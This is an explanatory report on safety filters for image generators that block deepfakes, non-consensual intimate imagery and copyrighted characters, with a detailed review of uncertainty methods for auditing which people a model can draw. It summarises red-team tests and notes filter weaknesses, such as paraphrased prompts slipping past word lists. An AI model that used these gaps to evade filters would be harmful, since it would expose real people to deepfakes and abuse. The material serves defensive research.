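# Filtering Prompts and Images to Block Deepfakes, Non-Consensual Imagery and Copyrighted Characters in Image Generators

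## What has to be blocked, and where a filter can act

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many can also edit a photograph that the user supplies. Designers, advertisers, teachers and hobbyists use these models every day, but some people use them to make nude pictures of classmates, fake scenes of politicians, or copies of cartoon characters owned by film studios.

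Companies that run image generators try to stop these uses with filters. A prompt filter checks the request before the model generates anything, and an output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models. At that volume, a filter that wrongly blocked one in a hundred harmless images would block about 30 million a week.

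### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most current generators have three main parts: a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and a decoder that turns the result into pixels. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion this way. Stable Diffusion is a widely used open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

The text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained together on pictures and their captions. The training pushed each picture's embedding towards that of its caption (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Disciplined Diffusion*), so texts and pictures with similar content have similar embeddings. Filter builders use this property to compare a new prompt with examples they have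 already marked as harmful, and they block the prompt when the similarity passes a set threshold.

Generation begins with random noise. At each step the network predicts which part of the current picture is noise, and the program subtracts some of that prediction. Zhang and colleagues' account of one step comes to this:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat{n}(x_t, e, t)}{a_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture with $t$ steps still to go, $e$ is the embedding of the prompt, and $\hat{n}$ is the noise that the network predicts. The designers choose a constant $a_t$ below 1 for each step in advance, which gives $b_t = (1-a_t^2)/\sqrt{1-(a_1 a_2 \cdots a_t)^2}$. $b_t$ sets how much of the predicted noise is removed, and dividing by $a_t$ rescales what is left. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at each step. The user's words enter the formula only through $e$, so two prompts with nearly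 the same embedding tend to give similar pictures even if their wording is very different. A filter that looks only at wording can therefore miss a prompt that gives much the same picture as one it blocks.

The steps operate on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which the decoder expands into pixels at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this arrangement and showed that it needs far less computation than removing noise from full-size pictures.

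Newer models follow the same outline with different parts. *Lens* (2026), a Microsoft model, uses a large language model as its text encoder and makes a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture in 20 noise-removal steps, which take about three seconds on one high-end chip. A faster version takes four steps and less than a second. Before generation, another language model rewrites a short request into a detailed prompt, a practice the Lens team calls standard. The text that reaches the generator can therefore differ from what the user typed, and a company has to decide whether to screen one or both. Some generators differ more from this outline. A sample picture published by OpenAI includes a whiteboard sketch of a process that goes from tokens to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and then to noise removal and pixels.

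### What each target depends on

A classifier trained on enough labelled pictures can detect nudity without information about who asked for the picture or why. But a company usually has to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery, rather than nudity alone. Such imagery consists of nude or sexual pictures of a real person, whether real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent.

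Much of that definition depends on facts outside the picture, as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It does not cover nudes that show no identifiable person, cartoonish bodies, pictures that reveal no intimate parts and no sexual activity, or consensual uses such as medical simulations. A realistic nude of a living woman falls under the ban but one of an invented woman who looks just like her does not, even though the two images could be identical in every pixel.

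In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish such pictures, subject to conditions and exceptions. A person counts as identifiable through a face, a likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark. Under the act, consent to the creation of a picture does not establish consent to its publication, so even perfect knowledge at the moment of generation would not settle whether the person consented to publication. The act's test of realism is narrower than the European one. A synthetic picture must be indistinguishable from an authentic one "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person", whereas the EU considers whether the face or body is lifelike and disregards how believable the setting is. A lifelike nude in an absurd setting might therefore be covered in the EU but not in the United States.

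An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so a company can learn this only from records. The European Union therefore expects systems intended for intimate material to include reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Operators of general-purpose generators have no such records, so they refuse all nudity, or refuse it whenever the face is recognisable or comes from an uploaded photograph. Each of these rules also blocks some lawful images.

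Deepfakes are realistic synthetic or altered pictures of real people. They may contain no nudity, which leaves a filter without even that visible cue. A well-made picture of two politicians shaking hands, for example, contains no sign that they never met. The operator needs to establish whether the face belongs to a real person, who that person is, and whether the picture would deceive people about something that matters. Names and reference photographs can help with famous people but are of little use for a private person whom only the user knows.

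Film studios have sued the makers of image generators over copyrighted characters, but a prompt or image doesn't show who owns a character or whether its use is permitted. Operators get round this by listing the characters to block. The test set for *InGuard* (2026), a safety system from the Chinese company Alibaba, treats five as forbidden: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. It treats Luffy, Conan and SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star as harmless, although they are also owned. It also allows a deliberate lookalike, "a round blue robot animal without ears". The list reflects a company's decision, and a new licence would change which pictures should be blocked. Snow White is a hard case even for a list, because anyone may draw the heroine of the Grimms' tale, while Disney's 1937 design is still under copyright in the United States.

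### Where a check can act

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a commercial system with checks at several points. A language model first checks the request against policy. A second model, which processes both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the generator and the image that comes out.

Blocking a request at the prompt saves the company the cost of generating an image. A filter can also check the prompt for any names the user typed. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for safety filters, includes a keyword filter that lists 202 political figures, 198 cartoon characters and 440 terms for logos. Such lists omit private individuals, such as the user's neighbour, and miss characters the user describes without naming.

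The prompt also doesn't determine what the picture will show. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) used a language model to rewrite news captions as sexually explicit prompts, then gave these to five open-weight models with the external filters switched off. Human annotators found sexual content in 47.6% of the resulting pictures, ranging from 32% to 66% depending on the model. The original captions produced such content in 0.8% of cases. A prompt filter therefore blocks some requests that would have produced harmless pictures, and it cannot catch the rare harmful picture that comes from an innocent prompt.

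An uploaded photograph shows a face, usually a real person's, which a text prompt cannot do. It does not show whether the user took the picture or copied it from a stranger's account, or whether the person in it has agreed to any change. The photograph and the instruction may each look innocent alone. A beach snapshot is ordinary, and a request to change an outfit could concern a shop mannequin. OpenAI therefore analyses the two together to look for malicious edits, such as those made by users of the chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs.

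A check can also run while the picture is still forming. *InGuard* estimates the clean picture midway through noise removal and halts generation if a classifier finds a risk. Stopping there saved 50% to 55.6% of the steps for the requests it halted. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a business that rents a generator over the internet normally lacks. The saving also matters less for a model that finishes in under a second.

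Only the finished picture shows what the model produced, so an output filter can find nudity however the prompt was worded. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes how Stable Diffusion's safety checker replaces a flagged picture with a black one. However, the filter acts only after the company has paid to generate the whole picture. The picture also comes without the name of the person shown or any record of whether a cartoon character is licensed. Comparing it with stored reference pictures can supply some of this information, but only for people and characters in the collection.

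### Changes to the model, and detectors after publication

All the checks so far sit around or inside a system that a company operates. Developers can instead alter the model itself. The *Lens* team used a classifier to remove sexual pictures from its training data, and OpenAI also filters its data. Other methods retrain a finished model until it no longer produces a chosen concept. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete a separate filter, whereas these changes are stored in the model. But these changes can also damage the model's ability to produce related harmless concepts, and further training can undo them. In the experiment by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, the model SDXL produced sexual content for 32% of the explicit prompts, and a version that hobbyists had retrained did so for 50%. The comparison is based on about 50 pictures from each.

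The European Union lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters among possible safeguards, and its law does not favour any one of them. A provider can break the ban even if its system was not intended for intimate imagery, provided the system foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks reasonable and adequate protection.

Detectors of synthetic images estimate whether a picture came from a camera or a model. This helps a newspaper or a social network, but not the generator's own operator, who already knows the generator's images are synthetic. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that detectors trained only on non-explicit pictures did worse on explicit ones. Further training on images from social media, some of them explicit, improved the results.

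Hidden watermarks and origin labels, both of which OpenAI attaches to its pictures, also act after release. So does the U.S. federal law that requires platforms to take down an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter usually scores each request or picture and blocks everything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 requests arrive, 20 of them harmful, and the filter sorts them as follows.

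| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All requests | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 2%. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Each of those 49 is a wrongful refusal. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or 27%. Almost three in four blocked requests were therefore harmless, even with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

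Precision depends on the base rate of harmful requests as well as on the filter. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, this filter would block 450 and 25 respectively, for a precision of 95%. On traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, its precision would fall below 2%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report high precision and low recall for the moderation tools they tested, but five in six of the pictures in their human-labelled sample came from harmful prompts, which inflates precision and makes the low recall the more informative result.

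Two further measures describe the scores and do not depend on the threshold a company has chosen. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. If the harmful request has the higher score in 18,620 of them, the AUROC is 0.95; guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. FPR95 is the false-positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful items. If catching 19 of the 20 harmful requests means blocking 147 harmless ones, FPR95 is 15%. A filter with a high AUROC can still have a poor FPR95, because a few harmful items with very low scores barely reduce the AUROC but require a much lower threshold.

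Recall also depends on what the test counts. A prompt filter's recall is the share of harmful requests it catches, while an output filter's is the share of harmful pictures it catches, and perhaps half of harmful requests lead to harmful pictures, as the rewritten news captions showed. OpenAI measures the outcome of the whole system. When testers gave one of its Images 2.5 models prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual content, 10.4% of attempts ended in a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% ended in a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. Recall was about 99.4% if every blocked attempt would otherwise have produced a forbidden picture. Every prompt in the test aimed at a violation, so the results give no false-positive rate, and OpenAI cautions that they do not reflect how often such prompts occur in ordinary use.

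## Finding out which people and characters a generator can draw

A keyword filter can list hundreds of politicians and cartoon characters, but a generator does not draw all of them equally well. If its training data contained thousands of captioned photographs of a president, the name alone may be enough to produce a likeness, but without any such photographs the same prompt produces a picture of someone else. A company that knows which names the generator has learned can concentrate its protection on those. A business that rents or downloads a model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it has to test the model to find out which names it has learned.

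*Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024; presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025) proposes Prompt-based UNCertainty estimation (PUNC). PUNC has a generator draw a picture from a prompt, has a second model describe it, and compares the description with the prompt.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and more training data would reduce it. Franchi and colleagues describe a generator trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of animals and objects. It has not learned the face of Fumio Kishida, the former Japanese prime minister, so its uncertainty is high when a prompt names him.

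Aleatoric uncertainty comes from a request that many different pictures could satisfy. If a user mistypes "fish" as "fis", the picture may show a fish or a fist. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives a purer example, a request to choose between A and B at random. The answer varies even though the request is clear and there is nothing more to learn.

Pictures from one prompt can differ for either reason. Ten pictures of "a politician at a desk" will show ten faces because the prompt allows it. Ten pictures of a named politician may show ten faces because the generator never learned the right one, and only this second kind of variation tells a company anything about the name. A useful test therefore has to separate the two. (Both are properties of the generator, and neither is the same as a filter's uncertainty about its own verdict.)

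Franchi and colleagues describe their work as the first to measure uncertainty in text-to-image models with respect to the prompt. At least one earlier paper, *Risk-Aware Image Generation by Estimating and Propagating Uncertainty*, presented an uncertainty-aware variant of Stable Diffusion for identifying failures and improving prompts.

### How PUNC scores a prompt

PUNC has three steps. The generator draws a picture $x$ from the prompt $c$. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, writes a caption $\hat{c}$ for the picture. A text-similarity measure then compares the two texts:

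$$x \sim p_\theta(x \mid c), \qquad \hat{c} = \text{caption}(x), \qquad S = \text{sim}(c, \hat{c})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the generator, whose output varies with the starting noise. A high $S$ means low uncertainty.

The published formula for the captioning step also lists the original prompt among the captioner's inputs. Anyone building this test should leave the prompt out, because a captioner given the name can repeat it whatever the picture shows. The sample captions do not suggest that this happened in the experiments. One picture was generated from a prompt about a tissue sample, for example, but its caption describes colourful rocks or crystals.

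PUNC separates the two kinds of uncertainty using recall and precision, which here count concepts rather than harmful requests. Recall is the share of the prompt's concepts that appear in the caption. If the generator has not learned a concept, it will probably leave it out, so low recall signals epistemic uncertainty. Precision is the share of the caption's concepts that were in the prompt. If the prompt leaves much open, the generator adds its own details, so low precision signals aleatoric uncertainty.

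A program cannot count concepts directly, so PUNC counts words. The measure ROUGE-1, which other researchers designed for grading automatic summaries, is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_w \min(n_c(w),\, n_{\hat c}(w))}{\sum_w n_c(w)}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_w \min(n_c(w),\, n_{\hat c}(w))}{\sum_w n_{\hat c}(w)}$$

where $n_c(w)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the prompt and $n_{\hat c}(w)$ the number of times it occurs in the caption.

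For example, the prompt "Mickey Mouse riding a red bicycle" has six words. If the generator has not learned Mickey, the caption might read "a grey mouse riding a red bicycle on a beach", which has ten. Five words match ("mouse", "riding", "a", "red" and "bicycle"). The word "a" occurs three times in the caption but counts once because the prompt contains it once. Recall is 5/6, or 83%, and precision is 5/10, or 50%. If the generator had drawn Mickey and the caption had read "Mickey Mouse riding a red bicycle on a beach", recall would have been 6/6 and precision 6/9, or 67%. The words "on a beach" lower precision in both cases because the prompt did not mention a place.

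The example also shows a weakness of recall, which counts every word equally. Omitting "Mickey", the one word that matters to a film studio, lowered recall by 17 points. A caption that named Mickey but said "pedalling" instead of "riding" would have lowered it by the same amount. In a 60-word prompt, a missing name would lower recall by less than two points.

Franchi and colleagues also used two variants. ROUGE-L replaces the count of matching words with the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. BERTScore gives partial credit for related words. It converts each word or word fragment into an embedding and finds its closest match in the other text by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Recall then averages these best matches over the prompt $C$, and precision averages them over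 the caption $\hat{C}$:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{u \in C}\max_{v \in \hat{C}} \cos(u,v), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\hat{C}|}\sum_{v \in \hat{C}}\max_{u \in C} \cos(u,v)$$

"Pedalling" would lose little under BERTScore, but a similar cartoon mouse with another name might lose little too.

### Comparison with methods that look only at pictures

Earlier methods estimated uncertainty from pictures alone, and Franchi and colleagues adapted three of them to prompts. DDPM-OOD takes a picture generated from the prompt, adds different amounts of noise, uses the generator to remove it, and measures how much each restored picture differs from the original. LMD covers parts of the picture and uses the generator to fill them in. The third method, 2XDM, generates two pictures from the same prompt and compares them. In all three, a large difference counts as high uncertainty.

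These comparisons are sensitive to changes that don't affect what a picture shows. If a generator swapped a zebra's black and white stripes, most of the animal's pixels would change, but it would still be a zebra. The methods also need more computation. With its original settings, DDPM-OOD needs about 50 times as many network runs as generating one ordinary picture. 2XDM needs two pictures, while PUNC needs one picture and one caption.

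The tests used four open-weight generators released between 2022 and 2024: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ, and SDXS, which generates an image in a single step. The familiar prompts were 20,000 detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs, written by GPT-4. The unfamiliar prompts described three kinds of image that the researchers expected to be rare in the training data: microscopy (10,000 prompts), remote sensing, or pictures of the ground from above (20,000), and textures (5,000). The researchers checked how well each method ranked the unfamiliar prompts as more uncertain than the familiar ones.

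The table shows AUROC followed by FPR95, both averaged over the generators. The PUNC rows use ROUGE-L recall with three different captioners, and the other rows compare pixels.

| Method | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUNC, Molmo as captioner | 90.8% / 40.8% | 89.0% / 49.3% | 57.0% / 89.4% |
| PUNC, LLaVA-Next as captioner | 69.0% / 68.6% | 65.1% / 81.4% | 41.1% / 94.4% |
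| PUNC, Llama 3.2 Vision as captioner | 47.0% / 98.1% | 53.8% / 94.7% | 52.5% / 97.0% |
| DDPM-OOD | 66.3% / 81.6% | 73.1% / 80.9% | 72.6% / 91.2% |
| LMD | 56.2% / 91.8% | 72.6% / 83.7% | 69.7% / 91.8% |
| 2XDM | 46.6% / 93.8% | 38.6% / 95.8% | 52.4% / 96.5% |

With Molmo, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, PUNC was clearly the best method on microscopy. But its FPR95 was 41% there and 49% on remote sensing, which would mean many false alarms.

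PUNC's lead on remote sensing shrinks when the older methods use LPIPS, a learned measure of how alike two pictures look, instead of pixel differences. With LPIPS, LMD averages 85.4% and slightly outperforms PUNC for SDXL (86.6% against 85.7%), while DDPM-OOD slightly outperforms PUNC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (86.1% against 83.6%). But both methods score below 25% on microscopy when they use LPIPS, so a user would have to know in advance which measure suits the subject.

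On textures, PUNC did worse than both DDPM-OOD and LMD. Those two methods require a generator with several steps, so their averages exclude SDXS. Without SDXS, PUNC's average on textures rises to 60.8%, still well below theirs. Franchi and colleagues suggest that the generators may have seen texture images in training. If so, the prompts were not really unfamiliar and should not have received high scores.

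The figures for 2XDM are mostly below 50%, the level expected from guessing, so pairs of pictures from unfamiliar prompts were often more alike than pairs from ordinary prompts. A generator can repeat its mistakes, so two poor imitations of a microscope slide may both be grey fields of small circles, while two good pictures of a dog differ in breed, pose and background. Using more pictures per prompt did not reliably help. In a test with seven pictures per prompt, reported in the supplement to the published version of *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, the AUROC on microscopy was 33% with pixel differences and 12% with LPIPS.

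### The captioner and the length of the prompt

PUNC's results depend heavily on the captioner. With LLaVA-Next instead of Molmo, the AUROC on microscopy fell from 91% to 69%, and with Llama 3.2 Vision it fell to 47%.

Part of LLaVA-Next's poor result may come from how the researchers built the test, because the same model wrote the unfamiliar prompts. One of these describes a tissue sample "possibly from a histological slide prepared for examination under a microscope". When LLaVA-Next captioned SDXL's picture for that prompt, it produced the same phrase word for word. Such shared phrasing raises recall, which makes an unfamiliar prompt look familiar. Molmo described the same picture as red, oval-shaped objects with white patterns. But Molmo's result could be inflated if its style is closer to GPT-4's than to LLaVA-Next's, because its captions would then match the ordinary prompts better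 for reasons unrelated to what the generator has learned.

The published supplement offers a partial remedy by averaging the BERTScore results of LLaVA-Next, Molmo and a third captioner, Qwen. Averaging raised the AUROC from 97.8% to 98.3% on microscopy, from 91.9% to 94.0% on remote sensing and from 84.4% to 91.2% on textures. The starting values match those of PixArt-Σ, the generator on which PUNC already worked best, so the gain on the other three generators is unclear.

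PixArt-Σ also has the advantage of accepting prompts of up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words), while the other three generators accept only 77. If a detailed prompt exceeds the limit, the generator never receives the end of it, so recall drops even for subjects it has learned, and ordinary prompts look uncertain. This could explain some of the gap on textures, where PUNC's AUROC was 84% for PixArt-Σ and between 46% and 51% for the others.

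Length is a larger problem in the test of aleatoric uncertainty. Franchi and colleagues compared the detailed descriptions with 2,000 vague prompts they wrote, such as "An image of" followed by an ImageNet category. ROUGE precision separated the two sets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.99% or more and an FPR95 of 0%.

Prompt length alone could produce this result. The number of matching words can't exceed the number of words in the prompt, so ROUGE-1 precision can't exceed the prompt's word count divided by the caption's. Molmo's description of the red ovals is 85 words long. Against a caption of that length, the five-word prompt "An image of a goldfish" can score at most 6%, while a 60-word prompt can score up to 71%. Counting the words in each prompt would probably separate the two sets just as well, without generating any images. A fair test would compare vague and specific prompts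 of equal length.

BERTScore has no such hard ceiling, although a longer prompt still gives each caption word more chances of a close match. On the vague prompts, BERTScore precision reached an AUROC of 99% with LLaVA-Next but only 59% with Molmo. The Molmo figure is doubtful because the tables list identical BERTScore precision results for Molmo and Llama in every row, probably because of a copying error.

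Two other tests gave weaker results. PUNC's ROUGE precision had an AUROC of 67% on 1,000 prompts that an attack program had altered. On prompts with spelling and grammar mistakes, its AUROC was 35%, meaning it ranked most of the damaged prompts as clearer than the originals, while BERTScore's was 74%. Removing half the words from the damaged prompts barely changed either figure. This is odd because shorter prompts should have lowered ROUGE precision, and it suggests that length does not explain every result in the tables.

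### Tests on politicians and cartoon characters

For named people, Franchi and colleagues did not use the caption comparison. They wrote 100 prompts naming leaders of G7 countries, generated pictures with the four models, and asked Molmo a yes-or-no question about whether the named politician was in the picture. This keeps the name from being diluted by other words. It also means that the recall and precision results above are not evidence for the politician test, or vice versa.

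They checked Molmo separately on real photographs, using up to 20 web photographs of each politician and photographs of people who were not politicians. The table's first four columns of figures give the share of generated pictures for which Molmo answered yes. The last two show its performance on the real photographs.

| Politician | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXS | PixArt-Σ | Molmo's precision | Molmo's recall |
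|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron | 98% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 82% | 100% |
| Joe Biden | 96% | 80% | 76% | 90% | 83% | 100% |
| Olaf Scholz | 88% | 88% | 82% | 78% | 55% | 100% |
| Justin Trudeau | 94% | 78% | 80% | 36% | 88% | 100% |
| Fumio Kishida | 88% | 62% | 70% | 62% | 83% | 33% |
| King Charles III | 94% | 60% | 40% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Giorgia Meloni | 21% | 18% | 28% | 15% | 61% | 73% |
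| Mean of all seven | 82.7% | 68.6% | 67.1% | 64.4% | | |

The published averages for the generators are higher, at 95.5%, 78%, 72.5% and 74%, but they cover only Trudeau, Charles, Macron and Biden, and leave out Kishida, Scholz and Meloni. The published supplement repeats these averages. When all seven people are included, SDXL still has the highest average, but PixArt-Σ drops from third place to last.

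The results for King Charles are the easiest to trust because Molmo made no mistakes on his photographs. SDXL had clearly learned his face, while SDXS produced it less than half the time. The 84% average for Scholz is much weaker evidence because Molmo was wrong almost half the time when it identified a photograph as Scholz. Some of the generated images counted as Scholz may therefore show other men.

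A recogniser's errors can be corrected for if they are known. Let $p$ be the true share of pictures that show the person, $r$ the recogniser's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share $y$ of yes answers is then

$$y = p\,r + (1-p)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{y - f}{r - f}$$

For Meloni, $y$ averages 20.5% and $r$ is 73%. If Molmo had no false positives, the true share would be 28%, and any false positives would make it lower. The four generators therefore seem to draw her badly, and Molmo's misses explain only part of the low score.

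The same calculation does not work for Kishida. Molmo recognised only a third of his real photographs but answered yes for 70.5% of the generated pictures. If it recognised him at the same rate in generated pictures, it must have answered yes for more than 70% of those that did not show him, because $y$ lies between $r$ and $f$. Alternatively, Molmo may recognise generated portraits more easily than photographs, perhaps because they exaggerate typical features. In either case, error rates measured on photographs do not apply to generated pictures here, and the Kishida figures are little evidence of what the generators can draw.

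The test of copyrighted characters followed the same plan, with 100 prompts each for Darth Vader, Pikachu, Mickey Mouse and Donald Duck. PixArt-Σ averaged 97.5%, SDXL 97%, SDXS 95.5% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 87.5%. The table, even in the published version, gives 8% for Donald Duck with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the row and column averages match only if the figure is 80%.

PixArt-Σ had the lowest average for politicians and the highest for characters, so a company cannot infer a generator's result for one from its result for the other. Molmo was also not checked on characters as it was on politicians. Nobody showed it official drawings of Donald Duck and drawings of other ducks, so its false-alarm rate for characters is unknown. A yes means Molmo recognised the character, which is a looser standard than the similarity a court would consider.

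Franchi and colleagues also used yes/no questions in a third test, where they prompted the generators for people of a stated sex and race in 13 jobs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the requested sex only half the time for six of the jobs, including nurse and firefighter. PixArt-Σ produced it every time.

### An audit before launch

High uncertainty usually serves as a warning, and a system that detects it can withhold a picture that is likely to be bad. For likenesses, the danger is low uncertainty, because a generator with low uncertainty about Macron can put him in a scene that never happened. When uncertainty is high, as it might be for Meloni, a generator draws an unknown woman, which deceives few people.

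A live filter cannot block everything the generator draws with low uncertainty, because that includes dogs, bicycles and sunsets. Low uncertainty indicates danger only when combined with a list of protected people and characters, and a company with such a list can match names against it without measuring uncertainty. PUNC also works only after the generator has drawn the picture. By then, checking whether the picture shows a protected person is more direct than estimating whether the generator could have drawn one.

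Franchi and colleagues say their results can help combat deepfakes and copyright infringement. However, their tests of politicians and characters set no blocking threshold and include no harmless requests, so they don't measure a filter's recall or false-positive rate. The tests do support an audit before launch, in which a company estimates how often the generator draws each person or character on its list, then decides where to add reference photographs, stricter checks or further training.

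To make such an audit more reliable than the published one, the company should switch off its filters during the test, since a refusal hides what the model can draw. It should also ask the recogniser about wrong names as well as the right one, because the yes answers to wrong names give a false-positive rate on generated pictures. A stronger recogniser than Molmo would help with people such as Kishida. Generating more pictures would also help, because even if none of 100 shows the person, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would produce many likenesses on a service with millions of users.

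A model that scores low on a name can still draw that person if a user uploads a photograph or, when the model's weights are open, retrains it on a few pictures. The audit covers only the names on the list and one version of the model, so a company has to repeat it after each update.

### Newer ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty

PUNC treats the generator as a closed box. Other researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty from the inside, by asking how much the output would change if training had produced a slightly different model. They start from a standard identity in statistics. For a prompt $c$, a picture $x$ and model parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training sets),

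$$\operatorname{Var}(x \mid c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\operatorname{Var}(x \mid c, \theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\!\left(\mathbb{E}[x \mid c, \theta]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first term is the variation that one fixed model produces from different starting noise. The second is the difference between the average pictures from different plausible models. Training several generators and comparing them would measure the second term, but Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) estimate in *EMoE* that training an equivalent set would take about 150,000 hours of chip time for each model.

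EMoE gets round this with a mixture of experts, a model that contains several specialised versions of some of its layers. Berry and colleagues used a generator that combines four publicly available models. Normally the generator blends the experts' outputs. EMoE instead separates them at the first such layer and runs four parallel paths from the same starting noise. After one noise-removal step, it measures the disagreement between the paths:

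$$\text{EU}(c) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\operatorname{Var}_{i}\,(m_{i,d})$$

Here $m_{i,d}$ is the $d$-th of the $D$ = 81,920 numbers in the middle of the network on path $i$. All paths start from the same noise, so random sampling does not contribute to the differences. The score is available before the generator finishes a picture, so unlike PUNC, it could in principle support a check at the prompt stage.

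Berry and colleagues tested EMoE on 10,000 English captions of everyday photographs and their Finnish translations, which they treated as unfamiliar prompts. EMoE's uncertainty estimates separated the two languages with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.571 for DECU, an earlier method that trains an ensemble of parts of the generator. That is modest for such an easy contrast, since the score for how well the picture matched the prompt fell from 31.4 in English to 16.4 in Finnish. Among 40,000 English prompts, the same score differed by only about 0.4 between the quarter with the lowest uncertainty and the quarter with the highest.

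The results for "pizza", which is the same word in both languages, are more promising for names. Of the Finnish prompts containing it, 47% were in the most certain quarter. One familiar word can therefore lower the uncertainty of an otherwise unfamiliar prompt, and a famous name might do the same. Berry and colleagues also found that prompt length had a small effect, so an audit with EMoE should use prompts of similar length.

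Bayesian methods create the plausible models by estimating how far the finished generator's parameters could move without fitting the training data noticeably worse, then sampling new versions from that range. To save computation, they usually vary only the last layer of the network. BayesDiff, an early example, tracks the resulting variation in each pixel through every noise-removal step.

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, found that backgrounds strongly affected BayesDiff's scores, with cluttered ones rated as uncertain and clear ones as certain. Their own method samples five versions of the generator, draws a picture with each from the same noise, and measures how much the pictures' CLIP embeddings differ. They generated 12,000 pictures, removed the 2,000 most uncertain, and compared the rest with real photographs using FID, a standard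 measure of distance where lower is better. With one generator, the FID was 7.9, compared with 9.5 after random removal and 9.2 with BayesDiff.

Each score required 250 network runs on top of the 50 for the picture itself. Using one sampled version and fewer steps reduced this to 25 extra runs and kept most of the benefit. But the method rates individual pictures, and a picture can be poor even when the generator has learned its subject well. To audit names, a tester would have to average the scores over many pictures of the same person. Jazbec and colleagues found that some ImageNet categories tend to give higher uncertainty than others, which suggests that such averages would carry some information about the subject. They also list detecting memorised pictures as future work, which would be closer to the copyright problem.

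Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* that BayesDiff mixes epistemic uncertainty with the randomness of sampling, and that methods restricted to the last layer miss uncertainty in the earlier layers. The second objection seems important for names. A generator combines the text with the picture throughout the network, so what it has learned about a face is unlikely to be stored only in the last layer.

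FLARE uses a random selection of parameters from all layers and holds the sampling noise fixed. The error from using only some of the parameters shrinks roughly with the square root of the number selected. To test FLARE, the researchers trained a classifier to tell generated data from real data, then measured how much of its advantage disappeared when they discarded the most uncertain samples. On simple wave patterns, FLARE removed 93% of the advantage, compared with 47% for a last-layer method and 13% for BayesDiff. The main experiments used artificial time series, which are far smaller and simpler than pictures, so it is uncertain how well FLARE would scale to a large image generator.

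These methods could improve on PUNC in one respect, because they do not need a recogniser. Molmo cannot confirm the face of a regional politician it was not trained to recognise, but disagreement inside the generator might still show whether the generator has learned the name. Like 2XDM, however, these methods can mistake an unknown name for a well-learned one if every version of a generator draws the same generic man in a suit. A proper comparison would run each method on famous, obscure and invented names, and have people judge which pictures are good likenesses. Without such evidence, asking a recogniser with measured error rates about each picture remains the better basis for an audit.

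## Screening the prompt

An audit of its generator gives a company a list of people and characters that the model can draw, and the company can then search every prompt for those names. This kind of word list is the simplest prompt filter. The other kinds, roughly in order of cost, are trained text classifiers, comparison with a bank of forbidden concepts, and language models that apply a written policy.

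### Word lists

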